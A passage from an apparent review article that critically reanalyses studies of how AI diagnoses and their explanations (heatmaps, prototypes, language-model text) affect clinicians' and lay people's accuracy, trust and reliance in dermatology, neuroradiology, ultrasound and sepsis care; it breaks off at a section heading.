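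| | No AI | AI diagnosis | AI diagnosis with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the AI | | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the AI was wrong | | 63.0% | 67.9% |
| Average confidence (1 to 10) | | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Average trust (1 to 10) | | 6.7 | 7.0 |

The AI's diagnosis alone raised accuracy significantly. Adding the explanation raised it by another 0.9 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.34). Accuracy improved for 52 clinicians, fell for 34 and stayed the same for 30.

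The paper reports that the explanation raised confidence by 12.25 percent and trust by 17.52 percent, but the averages in the table rose by only about a quarter of a point each, or 3.5 percent. The reported figures are probably averages of the percentage change in each rating, which exaggerates increases. For example, if one rating rises from 2 to 4 and another falls from 4 to 2, the changes of +100 and −50 percent average +25 percent, although the average rating is 3 both times.

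Clinicians agreed with the AI 2.4 percentage points more often when they saw the explanation (p = 0.009). When the AI's diagnosis was wrong, the increase was 4.8 points, but that estimate is uncertain (95 percent interval −1.2 to 10.9). Since the AI was right about 81 percent of the time, these figures imply that clinicians accepted about 80 percent of its correct diagnoses without the explanation and 82 percent with it. They also imply that the gap between clinicians' acceptance of correct and wrong diagnoses shrank from about 17 points to 14.

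Clinicians could agree with the AI more often only in cases where they had disagreed with it, and by these figures the AI was right in about 69 percent of those. Agreeing 2.4 percentage points more often would raise their accuracy by about 0.9 points even if they chose at random which of those cases to change, and that matches their actual gain. The explanations therefore seem to have made clinicians slightly more likely to agree with the AI, without helping them recognize its mistakes.

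### What the clinicians' trust depended on

Clinicians' trust depended far more on whether the AI agreed with them than on the explanation. Their trust ratings averaged 7.55 when the AI's diagnosis matched theirs and 4.80 when it did not. The radiographers in Rainey's study also trusted the AI more when it agreed with them. In both cases, clinicians whose own reading is wrong may trust the AI more when it repeats their error than when it is correct.

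The AI's stated certainty, by contrast, had no effect on trust. In the last round, average trust was 6.95 when the AI had strong evidence for at least one feature and 6.96 when it had none. If the less certain diagnoses were wrong more often, as the wording was meant to convey, clinicians should have trusted them less. Chanda and colleagues did not compare trust in correct and wrong diagnoses, so their study does not show how well clinicians' trust was calibrated.

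They did test whether clinicians trusted the AI more when it gave the same reasons as they had. In the first round, each clinician had picked features from the same list that the AI used. The overlap between the two sets of features is

overlap = 2 × features in common / (features the clinician picked + features the AI picked)

If a clinician picked two features and the AI picked three, with one in common, the overlap would be 2/5, or 0.4. The average overlap between clinicians and the AI was 0.27, about the same as between two clinicians looking at the same lesion (0.28).

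Among cases where the clinician and the AI agreed on the diagnosis, trust rose only slightly with overlap. The correlation was 0.087, which explains less than 1 percent of the variation in trust. For melanomas the correlation was 0.23, which explains about 5 percent, and for moles it was −0.10, so more overlap went with slightly less trust. The researchers suspect the result for moles arose because one annotator had labelled most of them "melanoma simulators", meaning moles that resemble melanoma, and many participants disagreed with that label.

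The researchers also correlated overlap with trust in the second round, before clinicians had seen the AI's reasons, and found no detectable link. The modest effect for melanomas therefore probably comes from clinicians recognising their own reasons in the AI's explanations. But shared reasons are an imperfect guide to accuracy, since a clinician and an AI trained on dermatologists' annotations can misread a lesion in the same way.

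### Everyone saw the explained AI last

All participants went through the three rounds in the same order, so the study cannot separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of a third look. By the last round, the clinicians had seen every lesion twice and the AI's diagnosis of it once. They were more used to the task and the tool, and seeing the same diagnosis again may have felt like confirmation. Any of these could raise a rating by a quarter of a point. Clinicians will still remember how the tool works after a two-week gap, even if the gap helps them forget particular lesions.

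The researchers randomly assigned clinicians to sets of images, but this does not solve the problem. They could have shown half the clinicians the explained AI in the second round and the plain AI in the third, or included a comparison group that saw the plain diagnosis twice. Chanda and colleagues do not list the order among their limitations. Practice could also have contributed to the 0.9-point gain in accuracy, in which case the explanation may have added nothing or done slight harm. Explanations may still improve accuracy slightly, since in the follow-up study *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists were 2.8 points more accurate with explained AI than with plain AI.

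Chanda and colleagues also concluded that clinicians with more experience of dermoscopy, the technique behind the magnified images, gained most from the explanations. The correlation between experience and gain was weak, at 0.20 (95 percent interval 0.02 to 0.37). Clinicians who rarely used dermoscopy lost the most accuracy when shown the explanations, but this group included only seven people, according to Nature Portfolio's *Reporting summary* for the study.

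### Four displays for primary care physicians

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned each participant to only one kind of display, which avoided order effects. They released the study as a preprint in December 2025, and *Nature Medicine* published it in August 2026. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) quotes the same main results from the published version.

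The 153 primary care physicians each diagnosed 12 photographs of skin conditions, such as Lyme disease and eczema, and typed up to three possible diagnoses in order. The AI was correct about 79 percent of the time. Its prediction and confidence figure appeared either alone or with a Grad-CAM heatmap, three similar images, or a short text.

GPT-4V, a language model that can process images, wrote the text. It received the photograph, the classifier's diagnosis and an instruction to explain the reason for that diagnosis, even when the diagnosis was wrong. It had no access to the classifier's calculations, so its text could be plausible but could not be based on how the classifier had reached the diagnosis.

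The table shows how much physicians' accuracy and confidence rose above their unaided levels, in percentage points after statistical adjustment. Accuracy here counts only the first diagnosis on each physician's list.

| Display | Rise in accuracy | Rise in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | 25.8 | 1.8 (p = 0.13) |
| Grad-CAM | 21.6 | 2.8 (p = 0.02) |
| Similar images | 21.0 | 2.4 (p = 0.07) |
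| Language-model text | 17.7 | 3.5 (p = 0.003) |

All four displays improved accuracy, and the differences between them were not significant. Physicians with the text gained 8.1 points less than those with the prediction alone, but the 95 percent interval runs from 20.7 points less to 4.4 more. Zewe writes in the MIT News article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians performed best with only a prediction. This is true of the averages, but the ranking could be due to chance.

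Physicians' confidence rose significantly when they saw a prediction with a Grad-CAM heatmap, while the rise with the prediction alone was not significant. However, the two rises differ by only one point, and that difference is far from significant (p = 0.57), so these results don't show that the heatmap itself raised confidence. Much of the increase may have come from the prediction.

Xu and colleagues also measured the correlation between confidence and accuracy, which was 0.08 without AI and 0.49 with the language-model text. When the AI was wrong, the match between the two worsened with the other displays but not with the text (p = 0.01). This comparison groups all displays without the text, apparently including the prediction alone, so it can't show whether heatmaps in particular worsened the match.

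The correlation of 0.49 is also based on little data. Its p-value of 0.010 implies about 26 data points, far fewer than the number of diagnoses, so each point is probably one physician's average. If so, the more confident physicians tended to be more accurate, but the correlation doesn't show whether a given physician was more confident when right than when wrong, which matters more for deciding when to ask a specialist.

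### Whether the physicians resisted wrong advice

Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5 percent of the time, so wrong predictions could lower their accuracy very little. Xu and colleagues call the physicians resilient because wrong predictions did not detectably do so with any display. Zewe makes the stronger claim that clinicians "caught AI errors". The low accuracy without AI makes both descriptions doubtful.

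Only about half of the physicians answered before seeing the AI's prediction, and each of them saw two or three wrong predictions, which makes about 190 cases. At 11.5 percent accuracy, they would have started with the right diagnosis in about 22 of these cases, or five or six per display. Even if they had abandoned all of those correct diagnoses, accuracy would have dropped by only 11.5 percentage points.

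The scoring also misses most of the wrong advice that physicians might have accepted. Suppose a photograph shows Lyme disease. A physician first writes "ringworm", then sees the AI's wrong prediction of pityriasis rosea, a common rash, and switches to that. The score is zero both before and after, even though the physician followed wrong advice. A much better test would be to count how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis, which the typed answers would make possible.

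Physicians clearly adopted many of the AI's correct suggestions. Their lists of three possible diagnoses included the right one in 16 percent of cases without AI and in about 60 percent with it. Rejecting the wrong suggestions while accepting so many correct ones would have required them to recognise errors in images they could rarely diagnose themselves. Some may have done so, but the unchanged accuracy isn't evidence of it.

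The researchers repeated the task with 320 medical students to see whether training made a difference. They called participants "deferential" if they were right only when the AI was right. Students fell into this group more often than physicians, by 6.7 percentage points (p = 0.037). But someone who ignores the AI and is right 11.5 percent of the time has a 78 percent chance of getting every wrong-advice case wrong if there are two such cases, and a 69 percent chance if there are three. Many of the "deferential" participants may therefore have made these errors because they lacked knowledge rather than because they deferred to the AI.

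The same definition undermines another finding, that deferential participants were less accurate before they saw any advice. People who can diagnose a lesion unaided are more likely to get one right despite the AI, and a single such answer excludes them from the deferential group. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from the lead author's department, is more careful than the MIT article and describes the influence of fluent explanations as fading with clinical training "sharply, though not completely".

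### Lay people had more to lose

The 623 lay participants had an easier task, which was to tell melanomas from moles in 12 photographs. They were right 69.7 percent of the time without AI, so wrong advice could do visible damage. The AI was right about ten of each person's images and wrong about two. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Display | All images | AI right | AI wrong |
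|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Grad-CAM | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Language-model text | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Displays that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong, as one would expect if they mainly made people more likely to agree with it. Grad-CAM results hardly differed from those for the prediction alone. The text display had the best overall results because most of the AI's advice was correct. If people responded the same way at other levels of AI accuracy, the text display would do better than the prediction alone when the AI was right more than about 58 percent of the time, and worse below that.

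There is moderate evidence that the text increased agreement with the advice. Compared with the prediction alone, the text did not significantly increase the benefit of correct advice or the harm of wrong advice, but the difference between these two effects was significant (p = 0.03).

Three dermatologists had rated the explanations for quality. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, people still gained about 11 points more from text than from a heatmap. When the AI was wrong and the explanation was highly rated, they lost 12 points more with text than with a heatmap. The doctors and medical students in Kayser and colleagues' study were also more willing to accept wrong advice when it came with a highly rated text explanation.

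The study's tutorial may have made the text more persuasive. Lay participants first learned the ABCDE rule for spotting melanoma, which covers signs such as asymmetry and an irregular border, and GPT-4V was prompted to follow the same rule. In one case the classifier mistook an unusual mole for a melanoma, and GPT-4V pointed out that the mole's two halves did not match. To someone who had just learned that asymmetry is a warning sign, this would have sounded like independent confirmation.

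With AI help, lay people mistook fewer moles for melanomas (accuracy on moles rose by 11.1 points), but their accuracy on melanomas barely changed (0.5 points, not significant).

Xu and colleagues warn that the lay and physician experiments are not directly comparable, and this also applies to their central contrast. Physicians may well be harder to mislead than the public, but to find out, researchers would need a task on which both groups start with a fair number of correct answers.

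### Answering before or after the AI

In both experiments, half of the participants gave their own diagnosis first and then saw the AI's. The others saw the AI's prediction from the start, answered, and then answered again with the prediction hidden. Final accuracy was about the same in both orders, with nonsignificant differences of half a point among lay people and two points among physicians.

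The preprint's summary nevertheless states that showing the AI first led to worse outcomes when it was wrong, and its discussion calls this "clear evidence" for letting people answer first. The main support is the share of participants labeled deferential. Among lay people, this share was 8.4 points higher on average when the AI came first, but the increase was not significant for any display. Among physicians who saw the language-model text, it was 19 points higher, though for them the deferential label partly reflects low accuracy. Asking people to answer before they see the AI's answer is a sensible precaution, but this experiment supports it only weakly.

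Answering first also does not make physicians immune to wrong advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians working in dermatology answered written questions, then saw a language model's answer with excerpts from medical sources, and could revise their own. Their first answers were right 70.8 percent of the time, so they had far more correct answers to lose than Xu's physicians, and their final answers were right 82.6 percent of the time. Their relative AI reliance was 64.3 percent and their relative self-reliance 64.6 percent. The sum of 129 percent means that they could tell good advice from bad to some extent, whereas the sum for Küper's dermatologists was below 100. But the result depended heavily on whether they thought that at least one excerpt supported the model's answer. When they did, they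 switched to the model's answer in 76.9 percent of the cases where it was right and they had been wrong, and kept only 8 of their 23 correct answers when the model was wrong. When they did not, the figures were 34.0 percent and 23 of 25. The counts are small, and the physicians rated the excerpts after seeing the model's answer, so some may have judged an excerpt supportive because the answer had already persuaded them.

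## Separating the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction

Many studies of heatmaps compare doctors working alone with doctors who see both the heatmap and the AI's answer, so any improvement could come from the answer. In *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax* (2026), for example, six intensive care doctors looked for air around the lung on X-rays, then did so again straight after seeing the software's heatmaps. The words "pneumothorax, left" might have helped them just as much as a heatmap over the left lung.

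To separate the two effects, researchers need a condition in which clinicians see the prediction without an explanation. The usual solution is a staged design like that of Chanda's melanoma study, in which the same clinicians work alone, then with the prediction, then with an explanation as well. The total gain splits into two parts:

total gain = (prediction only − alone) + (prediction and explanation − prediction only)

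Only the second part can be due to the explanation, and the order of the stages may also have contributed to it, as it may have in Chanda's study. Three staged studies, on brain tumours, fetal ultrasound and breast ultrasound, show how much separating the two effects matters.

### Brain tumours: 13 changed answers out of 759

Jin, Fatehi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, asked 35 neurosurgeons in Canada, most still in training, to classify brain tumours called gliomas from 25 MRI scans. For each scan, they decided whether the tumour was a glioblastoma, the most aggressive kind, or a lower-grade glioma. They answered first alone, then after seeing the AI's prediction, and finally after seeing a heatmap. Six did not finish the study.

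The heatmaps came from SmoothGrad, which measures how strongly each point in the image affects the output and averages the result over several copies of the image with random noise added. The researchers chose it from 16 methods because it did best in a deletion test of faithfulness. It scored 0.33 on a scale from −1 to 1, which is better than a random map but far from a full account of the model.

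| | Alone | With prediction | With prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| Agreement with the AI | 81.0% | 86.8% | 87.2% |
| Answers changed at this stage, out of 759 | | 44 | 13 |
| Changes that corrected an error | | 36 | 9 |

Showing the prediction raised accuracy by 5.2 percentage points (p = 0.002). Adding the heatmap raised it by another 0.8 points, which was not significant (p = 0.35). Without the middle stage, which showed the prediction but no heatmap, the full gain of 6.0 points would have been attributed to the heatmap. Ud Din and colleagues still make this mistake, counting the full rise from 82.5 to 88.5 percent as a benefit of explanation.

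After the heatmap, accuracy stayed the same for 24 of the 35 physicians, rose for eight and fell for three. The average gain was 0.8 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval of about −0.3 to 2.0 when calculated from these individual changes. More than 40 percent of the gain came from one physician who stopped after eight scans, so that a single additional correct answer raised their accuracy by 12.5 points.

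The study provides much less evidence on whether the heatmap helped physicians catch the AI's errors, because the AI was wrong about only three scans. On one of them, all 29 physicians who graded the scan agreed with the AI at every stage, and Jin and colleagues suspect that the reference label may be wrong. Thirty physicians graded each of the other two scans. On each, 25 were right when working alone and 21 after seeing the AI's wrong answer. After they saw the heatmap, 23 were right on one scan and 20 on the other.

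The physicians had also rated how well each heatmap matched their own judgement, from 0 to 10. A low rating did not reliably indicate a wrong prediction. The heatmaps for these two scans averaged 5.1 and 4.1, below the overall average of 6.1, but the two lowest-rated heatmaps in the study, at 3.1 and 3.9, accompanied correct predictions.

Physicians had some ability to judge the AI's advice before they saw any heatmap. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to its answer in 36 of 94 cases, a relative AI reliance of 38 percent. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 42 of 50 cases, a relative self-reliance of 84 percent. The two rates sum to 122 percent, well above what random switching would give, though the 84 percent depends on just two scans.

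### Why the neurosurgeons learned little from the heatmap

The main complaint in interviews with five of the neurosurgeons was that the heatmap showed which parts of the image the model had used but not what it had detected there. One surgeon, who said that "a picture is never an explanation," wondered whether a highlighted area meant dead tissue in the middle of the tumour, a sign of glioblastoma. That made no sense, because the heatmap had left more dead tissue unmarked elsewhere.

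The heatmaps also highlighted areas outside the tumour, including the brain's fluid-filled ventricles. Some surgeons took this as a reason to distrust the prediction. One would have rejected such a prediction even if it was correct, but found it reassuring to see what the system had used. Another did not know how to interpret such heatmaps.

Surgeons wanted the features they would name themselves, such as swelling, the pattern of contrast enhancement or a shift of the brain's midline, rather than a coloured area. Several also asked how confident the model was and which patients it had been trained on.

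The heatmap helped when it highlighted something a surgeon had missed, such as a small second tumour. One surgeon described using it mainly after disagreeing with the AI. This surgeon reconsidered if the heatmap showed a new finding, but usually kept the original answer if it highlighted features they had already used, because it gave no reason to interpret those features differently. This suggests that a heatmap is more useful for finding lesions than for grading a tumour that is already visible.

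The study can't show how the heatmap affected trust. Physicians' average trust rose from 5.3 to 6.7 out of 10 when they saw the AI's accuracy figures, and was 6.6 after all 25 scans. The researchers did not ask physicians to rate their trust after seeing the prediction but before seeing the heatmap, so the last rating reflects both.

### Fetal ultrasound: the same explanation helped some and hindered others

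In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) had nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar give numerical estimates of gestational age (how far a pregnancy has progressed) from ultrasound images of the fetal head. Sonographers normally measure the head and consult a growth chart. In this study, participants had to judge by eye, which none of them had been trained to do.

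The AI compared parts of each image with parts of training images, called prototypes, and combined the similarities into an estimate of the fetus's age, such as 18 to 20 weeks. The explanation showed the most important prototypes beside the new image, with heatmaps marking the areas that matched. It was meant to show, for example, that a fetus is probably about 30 weeks old because parts of its head resemble those of a 30-week fetus. Unlike Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad, this comparison is part of how the model makes its prediction.

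Participants assessed 65 images at each stage, with at least 24 hours between stages:

| | Alone | With prediction | With prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Estimates within the AI's range | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Weight of advice | | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |

The AI's average error was 9.4 days, so participants would have done better by copying it. Seeing the prediction significantly reduced their error. Adding explanations reduced it by a further 1.4 days, which was not significant (p = 0.6), although the published test treated the two stages as if different people had taken part. A calculation from the ten individual changes gives a 95 percent interval from 4.5 days better to 1.7 days worse, so the explanations could have had a useful benefit or done a small harm.

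Participants also varied widely around this average. With explanations, errors fell by about 7 days for two people and by 6 for another, but rose by more than 4 days for two others. One participant's agreement with the AI rose from 49 to 98 percent, and their error fell by 7.1 days. Another's agreement dropped from 97 to 69 percent, and their error rose by 4.4 days. This second participant had lost interest in the algorithm because of the explanations and stopped revealing its predictions, so the explanations also removed the benefit of the predictions.

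Age, experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit. Participants who later described the explanations as helpful tended to improve more (r = −0.74 between helpfulness and the change in error). Nicolson and colleagues suggest that participants knew when the explanations were helping them. But the AI was much more accurate than the participants, so anyone who followed it more closely because of the explanations would also have improved.

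### A definition of appropriate reliance for estimates

Appropriate reliance is harder to define for a number than for a diagnosis, because an estimate can be more or less wrong. Nicolson and colleagues avoid choosing a cut-off for "correct" advice by checking whether the AI's estimate was closer to the true age than the participant's first estimate, and whether the participant then moved their estimate closer to the AI's.

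| | AI closer to the truth | AI not closer to the truth |
|---|---|---|
| **Moved towards the AI** | Appropriate reliance | Over-reliance |
| **Did not move towards it** | Under-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

Suppose a fetus is 30 weeks old, a sonographer first estimates 26 weeks and the AI predicts 29. Moving to 27 is appropriate reliance, and staying at 26 is under-reliance. If the AI instead predicts 36, its prediction is further from the truth than the sonographer's estimate, so any move towards it counts as over-reliance. This includes a move to 28, even though it halves the sonographer's error. The researchers accept this because they are judging whether the participant had good reason to follow the AI, not whether the estimate happened to improve.

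Reliance was appropriate for 65.8 percent of images with the prediction alone and 69.2 percent with explanations, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.3). Even a significant rise might only have meant more agreement with the AI. Someone who always moves towards the AI will get a score equal to the share of images on which the AI is better, and that share is probably large with an AI this accurate. With explanations, under-reliance was still about twice as common as over-reliance.

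When explanations appeared, participants reported less trust in the AI but followed it slightly more, though none of these changes was significant. Agreement with "I trust the algorithm" fell from 3.3 to 3.0 out of 5, and agreement with "I distrust the algorithm" rose from 2.5 to 3.1. The results do not establish that explanations lower trust while increasing use, nor do they support the researchers' original hypothesis that explanations would increase trust and thereby reliance. By the end of the study, participants were also less comfortable with the idea of using such algorithms in their own practice (3.5 out of 5, down from 4.3).

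Confidence rose slightly at each stage. The last increase was statistically significant but only 0.06 points, and it may have occurred because participants were doing the task for the third time.

### Breast ultrasound: more information, lower accuracy

Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024), in *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, divided the explanation itself into stages. Their participants were 28 clinicians in the United States, including 17 radiologists and five oncologists. They classified ultrasound images of the breast as healthy, benign tumour or malignant tumour, first alone and then with four systems, each time for ten images. Everyone used the systems in the same order:

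1. The AI's classification.
2. The classification with a probability for each of the three answers.
3. The same information with an outline of the suspected tumour.
4. The same information with separate outlines for areas of high and low confidence.

The outlines came from a network trained to find the borders of tumours. They show where the software located a tumour, not how much each area contributed to the diagnosis, so they are not attention weights or saliency maps.

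The table adds the published differences to the first system's averages. Trust and agreement are on five-point scales, and the last column gives time relative to the first system.

| System | Trust | Agreement | Accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 3.03 | 3.22 | 73.6% | 100% |
| With probabilities | 2.98 | 3.17 | 74.1% | 121% |
| With tumour outline | 3.09 | 3.26 | 66.3% | 103% |
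| With high- and low-confidence outlines | 2.89 | 3.08 | 66.8% | 155% |

Trust did not differ significantly between the systems. Accuracy was significantly lower, by about 7 points, with either kind of outline than with the classification alone. The fourth system also took significantly longer and had slightly lower agreement (p = 0.048). Clinicians found it harder to understand than the first. Rezaeian and colleagues conclude that the simplest system was the best of the four, and that explanations may do more harm than good.

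That conclusion depends on the four sets of images being equally difficult, and on the AI being equally accurate on each. The AI was right 81 percent of the time in testing, but in a set of ten images, one extra mistake lowers its accuracy by 10 points. A clinician who always agreed with the AI would also lose 10 points, whatever the screen showed. The paper doesn't give the AI's accuracy for each set, so differences in its accuracy could account for the whole drop.

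The scoring method adds another uncertainty. Clinicians using the AI rated their agreement with its answer, and had to choose an answer themselves if their rating was below neutral. If it was above neutral, the researchers counted the AI's answer as theirs. Average agreement was only just above neutral, so many ratings may have been neutral, and the paper doesn't explain how the researchers scored them.

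*Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025) appears to report more results from the same experiment. Stress was higher with the tumour outline than with the classification alone (p = 0.015), while mental demand did not change detectably. When the AI's highest probability was below 90 percent, clinicians trusted it less, agreed with it less and took longer than with the first system, which showed no probabilities. This response is sensible if those predictions were less reliable.

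The companion paper also concludes that high probabilities caused over-reliance, based on a 1.5-point fall in accuracy that it reports as significant (p = 0.020). It reports a larger fall of 8.7 points with low probabilities as not significant (p = 0.675). If both results are right, the second estimate is about 30 times less precise than the first, which is hard to believe for two groups of images from one experiment. The table may contain an error, and the claim about over-reliance should not be accepted until someone has checked the table.

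### What the order of the stages can hide

In the brain tumour and fetal ultrasound studies, roughly 85 percent of the total improvement came with the prediction. In the breast study, accuracy fell when outlines appeared. None of the three studies found a significant gain in accuracy from the explanation, but the order of the stages could have distorted each result differently.

The physicians in Jin's study completed all three stages for one scan before starting the next, and each saw the scans in a random order, so practice can't explain much of the difference between stages. But anchoring, the tendency to stick with an earlier judgement, may have reduced the heatmap's effect. By the time the heatmap appeared, physicians had already answered twice and compared their view with the AI's. They might have used the same heatmap more if they had seen it before their first answer. The narrow interval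 around the heatmap's effect therefore applies to heatmaps shown last.

There is some evidence that making a provisional decision before seeing AI advice affects whether clinicians agree with it. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Wilson and Fisher (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI advice that appeared either at the start or after a provisional decision. Those who had to decide first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether its advice was right or wrong.

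The gaps of a day or more in Nicolson's study probably weakened anchoring, but they gave participants more opportunity to learn. In the second stage, participants saw 65 head images with fairly accurate ages attached, which could have taught them to estimate age by eye. They could therefore have improved in the third stage even if they ignored the explanations. Learning could also have hidden some harm caused by the explanations.

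In the breast study, practice should have improved accuracy with the later systems, yet accuracy fell. Fatigue could have lowered it, since the systems with outlines always came last. If the later images were harder, that alone could explain the drop.

The studies also have low statistical power. Jin and colleagues calculated that they needed 13 participants, but they based this on the large effect of the prediction in a pilot study, and a heatmap would be expected to have a smaller effect. A study of ten participants who varied as much as Nicolson's would have an 80 percent chance of detecting an average improvement only if the true improvement were at least about 4.3 days, which is more than half the improvement from the prediction itself.

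Researchers can avoid the order problem by comparing groups, as Xu and colleagues did with skin conditions. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* (2025), all participants first diagnosed genetic conditions from photographs of faces without help. One group then saw the AI's predictions and probabilities, and the other saw these with saliency maps and scores for regions of the face. Both groups had a second look and the same amount of practice, so if one improved more than the other, that would suggest the explanations made the difference. Overall, AI support had limited effect on diagnostic performance. However, this design needs more participants, because differences between people no longer cancel out.

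A single comparison between groups still can't show whether an effect lasts. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance dealt with changes in behaviour over repeated use. They divide the total effect at a given moment into two parts:

total effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

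Suppose that on their fiftieth patient, doctors without a tool are right 70 percent of the time, doctors who have just received it 76 percent, and doctors who have had it all along 73 percent. The immediate effect is +6 points, the habituation effect is −3 and the total is +3. The doctors who had the tool all along may have become careless or begun to ignore it.

Wang and Baiocchi propose a trial in which some clinicians always have the tool, some never do, and others gain or lose it at different times. They designed it to measure the effect of assistance as a whole, but researchers could adapt it to explanations by showing every clinician the prediction throughout and switching only the heatmap on or off. Clinicians with and without the heatmap would then have equal practice with the predictions, and researchers could test whether those who lost the heatmap retained anything useful they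 had learned from it.

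## Eye tracking: whether clinicians look at the explanations

Eye tracking records where clinicians look and for how long, which can help show why an explanation didn't improve their accuracy. They may have ignored it, or they may have studied it and learned nothing useful. Accuracy figures look the same in both cases, and ratings don't settle the question because people can call an explanation useful after barely glancing at it.

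### What an eye tracker records

An eye tracker uses a camera, which may sit in a pair of glasses or above a screen, to follow the pupils and calculate where a person is looking. Eyes move in jumps, and each pause between jumps is called a fixation. Researchers mark regions, such as the X-ray, the AI's answer and the explanation, and count the fixations in each. They may also measure dwell time (the total time spent looking at a region), the time until the first fixation on it, and how often the gaze switches between two regions.

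A large region attracts more looks than a small one by chance, so researchers sometimes use a ratio:

gaze ratio = share of gaze on the region / share of the view that the region fills

An explanation that fills 5 percent of the view and gets 20 percent of the gaze has a gaze-to-area ratio of 4. None of these measures shows whether a clinician understood or believed the explanation. A doctor who looks at a heatmap for ten seconds may be learning from it or struggling to work out what the colours mean.

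### Doses for simulated sepsis patients

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, tracked the gaze of 19 intensive care physicians in a hospital simulation suite in London. Each physician treated six simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each patient, they examined a mannequin, a vital signs monitor and a paper chart. A researcher playing the nurse then asked what doses of fluid and vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure) they would give for the next hour. After they answered, a large screen showed an AI's recommended doses, and the physicians could change their own.

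The researchers invented the recommendations. Four were safe, and two were unsafe because they gave far too much or too little of one or both drugs. Four explanations appeared with every recommendation, one in each corner of the screen:

- a sentence on how much better the AI rated its recommendation than the alternatives
- the predicted change in the patient's short-term risk of death
- a ranking of the five most important pieces of patient data
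- the three past cases that had most influenced the AI

None of these was a heatmap or a display of attention weights, though the ranking, like a highlight, picks out the data that mattered most.

Another 19 physicians took part but had no usable gaze data, mainly because the glasses could not track their pupils. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports the decisions of all 38. The table combines the two papers.

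| | Safe advice | Unsafe advice |
|---|---|---|
| Would stop the AI from giving its doses automatically | 29% | 83% |
| Wanted a senior or second opinion | 36% | 57% |
| Average change in fluid dose (ml/h) | 80 | 40 |
| Average change in vasopressor dose (mcg/kg/min) | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Fixations on the whole AI screen | 704 | 962 |
| Fixations on an explanation | 75 | 94 |

The physicians clearly distinguished safe from unsafe advice. The paper's abstract gives a larger contrast, 92 percent for unsafe advice against 29 percent for safe advice, but the 92 percent also includes physicians who asked for a senior opinion, while the 29 percent includes only those who would have stopped the advice.

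The physicians' own doses are less reassuring. After unsafe advice, the average vasopressor dose changed by 0.08, twice the typical distance between one physician's first dose and the group's average. Physicians still ended up 0.30 away from the AI's dose, so if they had moved towards it, they had covered about a fifth of the distance. After safe advice, they moved 0.01 and ended up 0.04 away, which is also about a fifth. These fractions are rough because the changes come from all 38 physicians and the final distances from 19, but they fit Festor and colleagues' finding that the weight of advice did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations. A physician might refuse to let a machine give a dangerous dose and still move their own dose towards it. The physicians most influenced by unsafe advice also tended to ask for a second opinion, which might have corrected the dose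 on a real ward.

### Why the explanations did not "rescue" the physicians

Physicians looked at the AI screen 37 percent more when the advice was unsafe (p = 0.002), but they did not look detectably more at any of the explanations. Nagendran and colleagues conclude that the explanations did not appear to "rescue" physicians from unsafe advice. Physicians also did not look back at the chart, monitor or mannequin significantly more often to find out what was wrong.

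The physicians did look at the explanations. If 75 and 94 are averages for a single explanation, as the wording suggests, the four together received about 40 percent of all fixations on the screen. The rise from 75 to 94 is an increase of 25 percent, but the published intervals are compatible with anything from a slight fall to a rise of more than half. Nagendran and colleagues acknowledge that they had too few physicians to detect a difference.

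A more serious problem is that each patient's four explanations were the same whether the recommended dose was safe or unsafe. The researchers did this to keep the experiment simple, but it meant that even a physician who studied the screen for several minutes could have caught the error only by noticing that an explanation did not fit the dose. The study also had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether physicians would have done better or worse without them.

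Physicians may not have needed an explanation. They had just examined the patient and chosen a dose, and the unsafe recommendations were deliberately extreme. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026), a later experiment without eye tracking, tested 228 critical care physicians on complex cases where the AI often gave poor advice. Those who received simple recommendations chose the best treatment in 56.3 percent of decisions, compared with 31.8 percent if they had always followed the AI, so clinical knowledge can evidently protect physicians from much bad advice.

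The gaze results also come mostly from junior physicians. Festor and colleagues saw no evidence that the missing gaze data had biased the sample, but 55 percent of all participants had at least five years' experience in intensive care, compared with 32 percent of those with gaze data. By these figures, about 15 of the 19 physicians without gaze data had that much experience.

### Looking at an explanation and finding it useful

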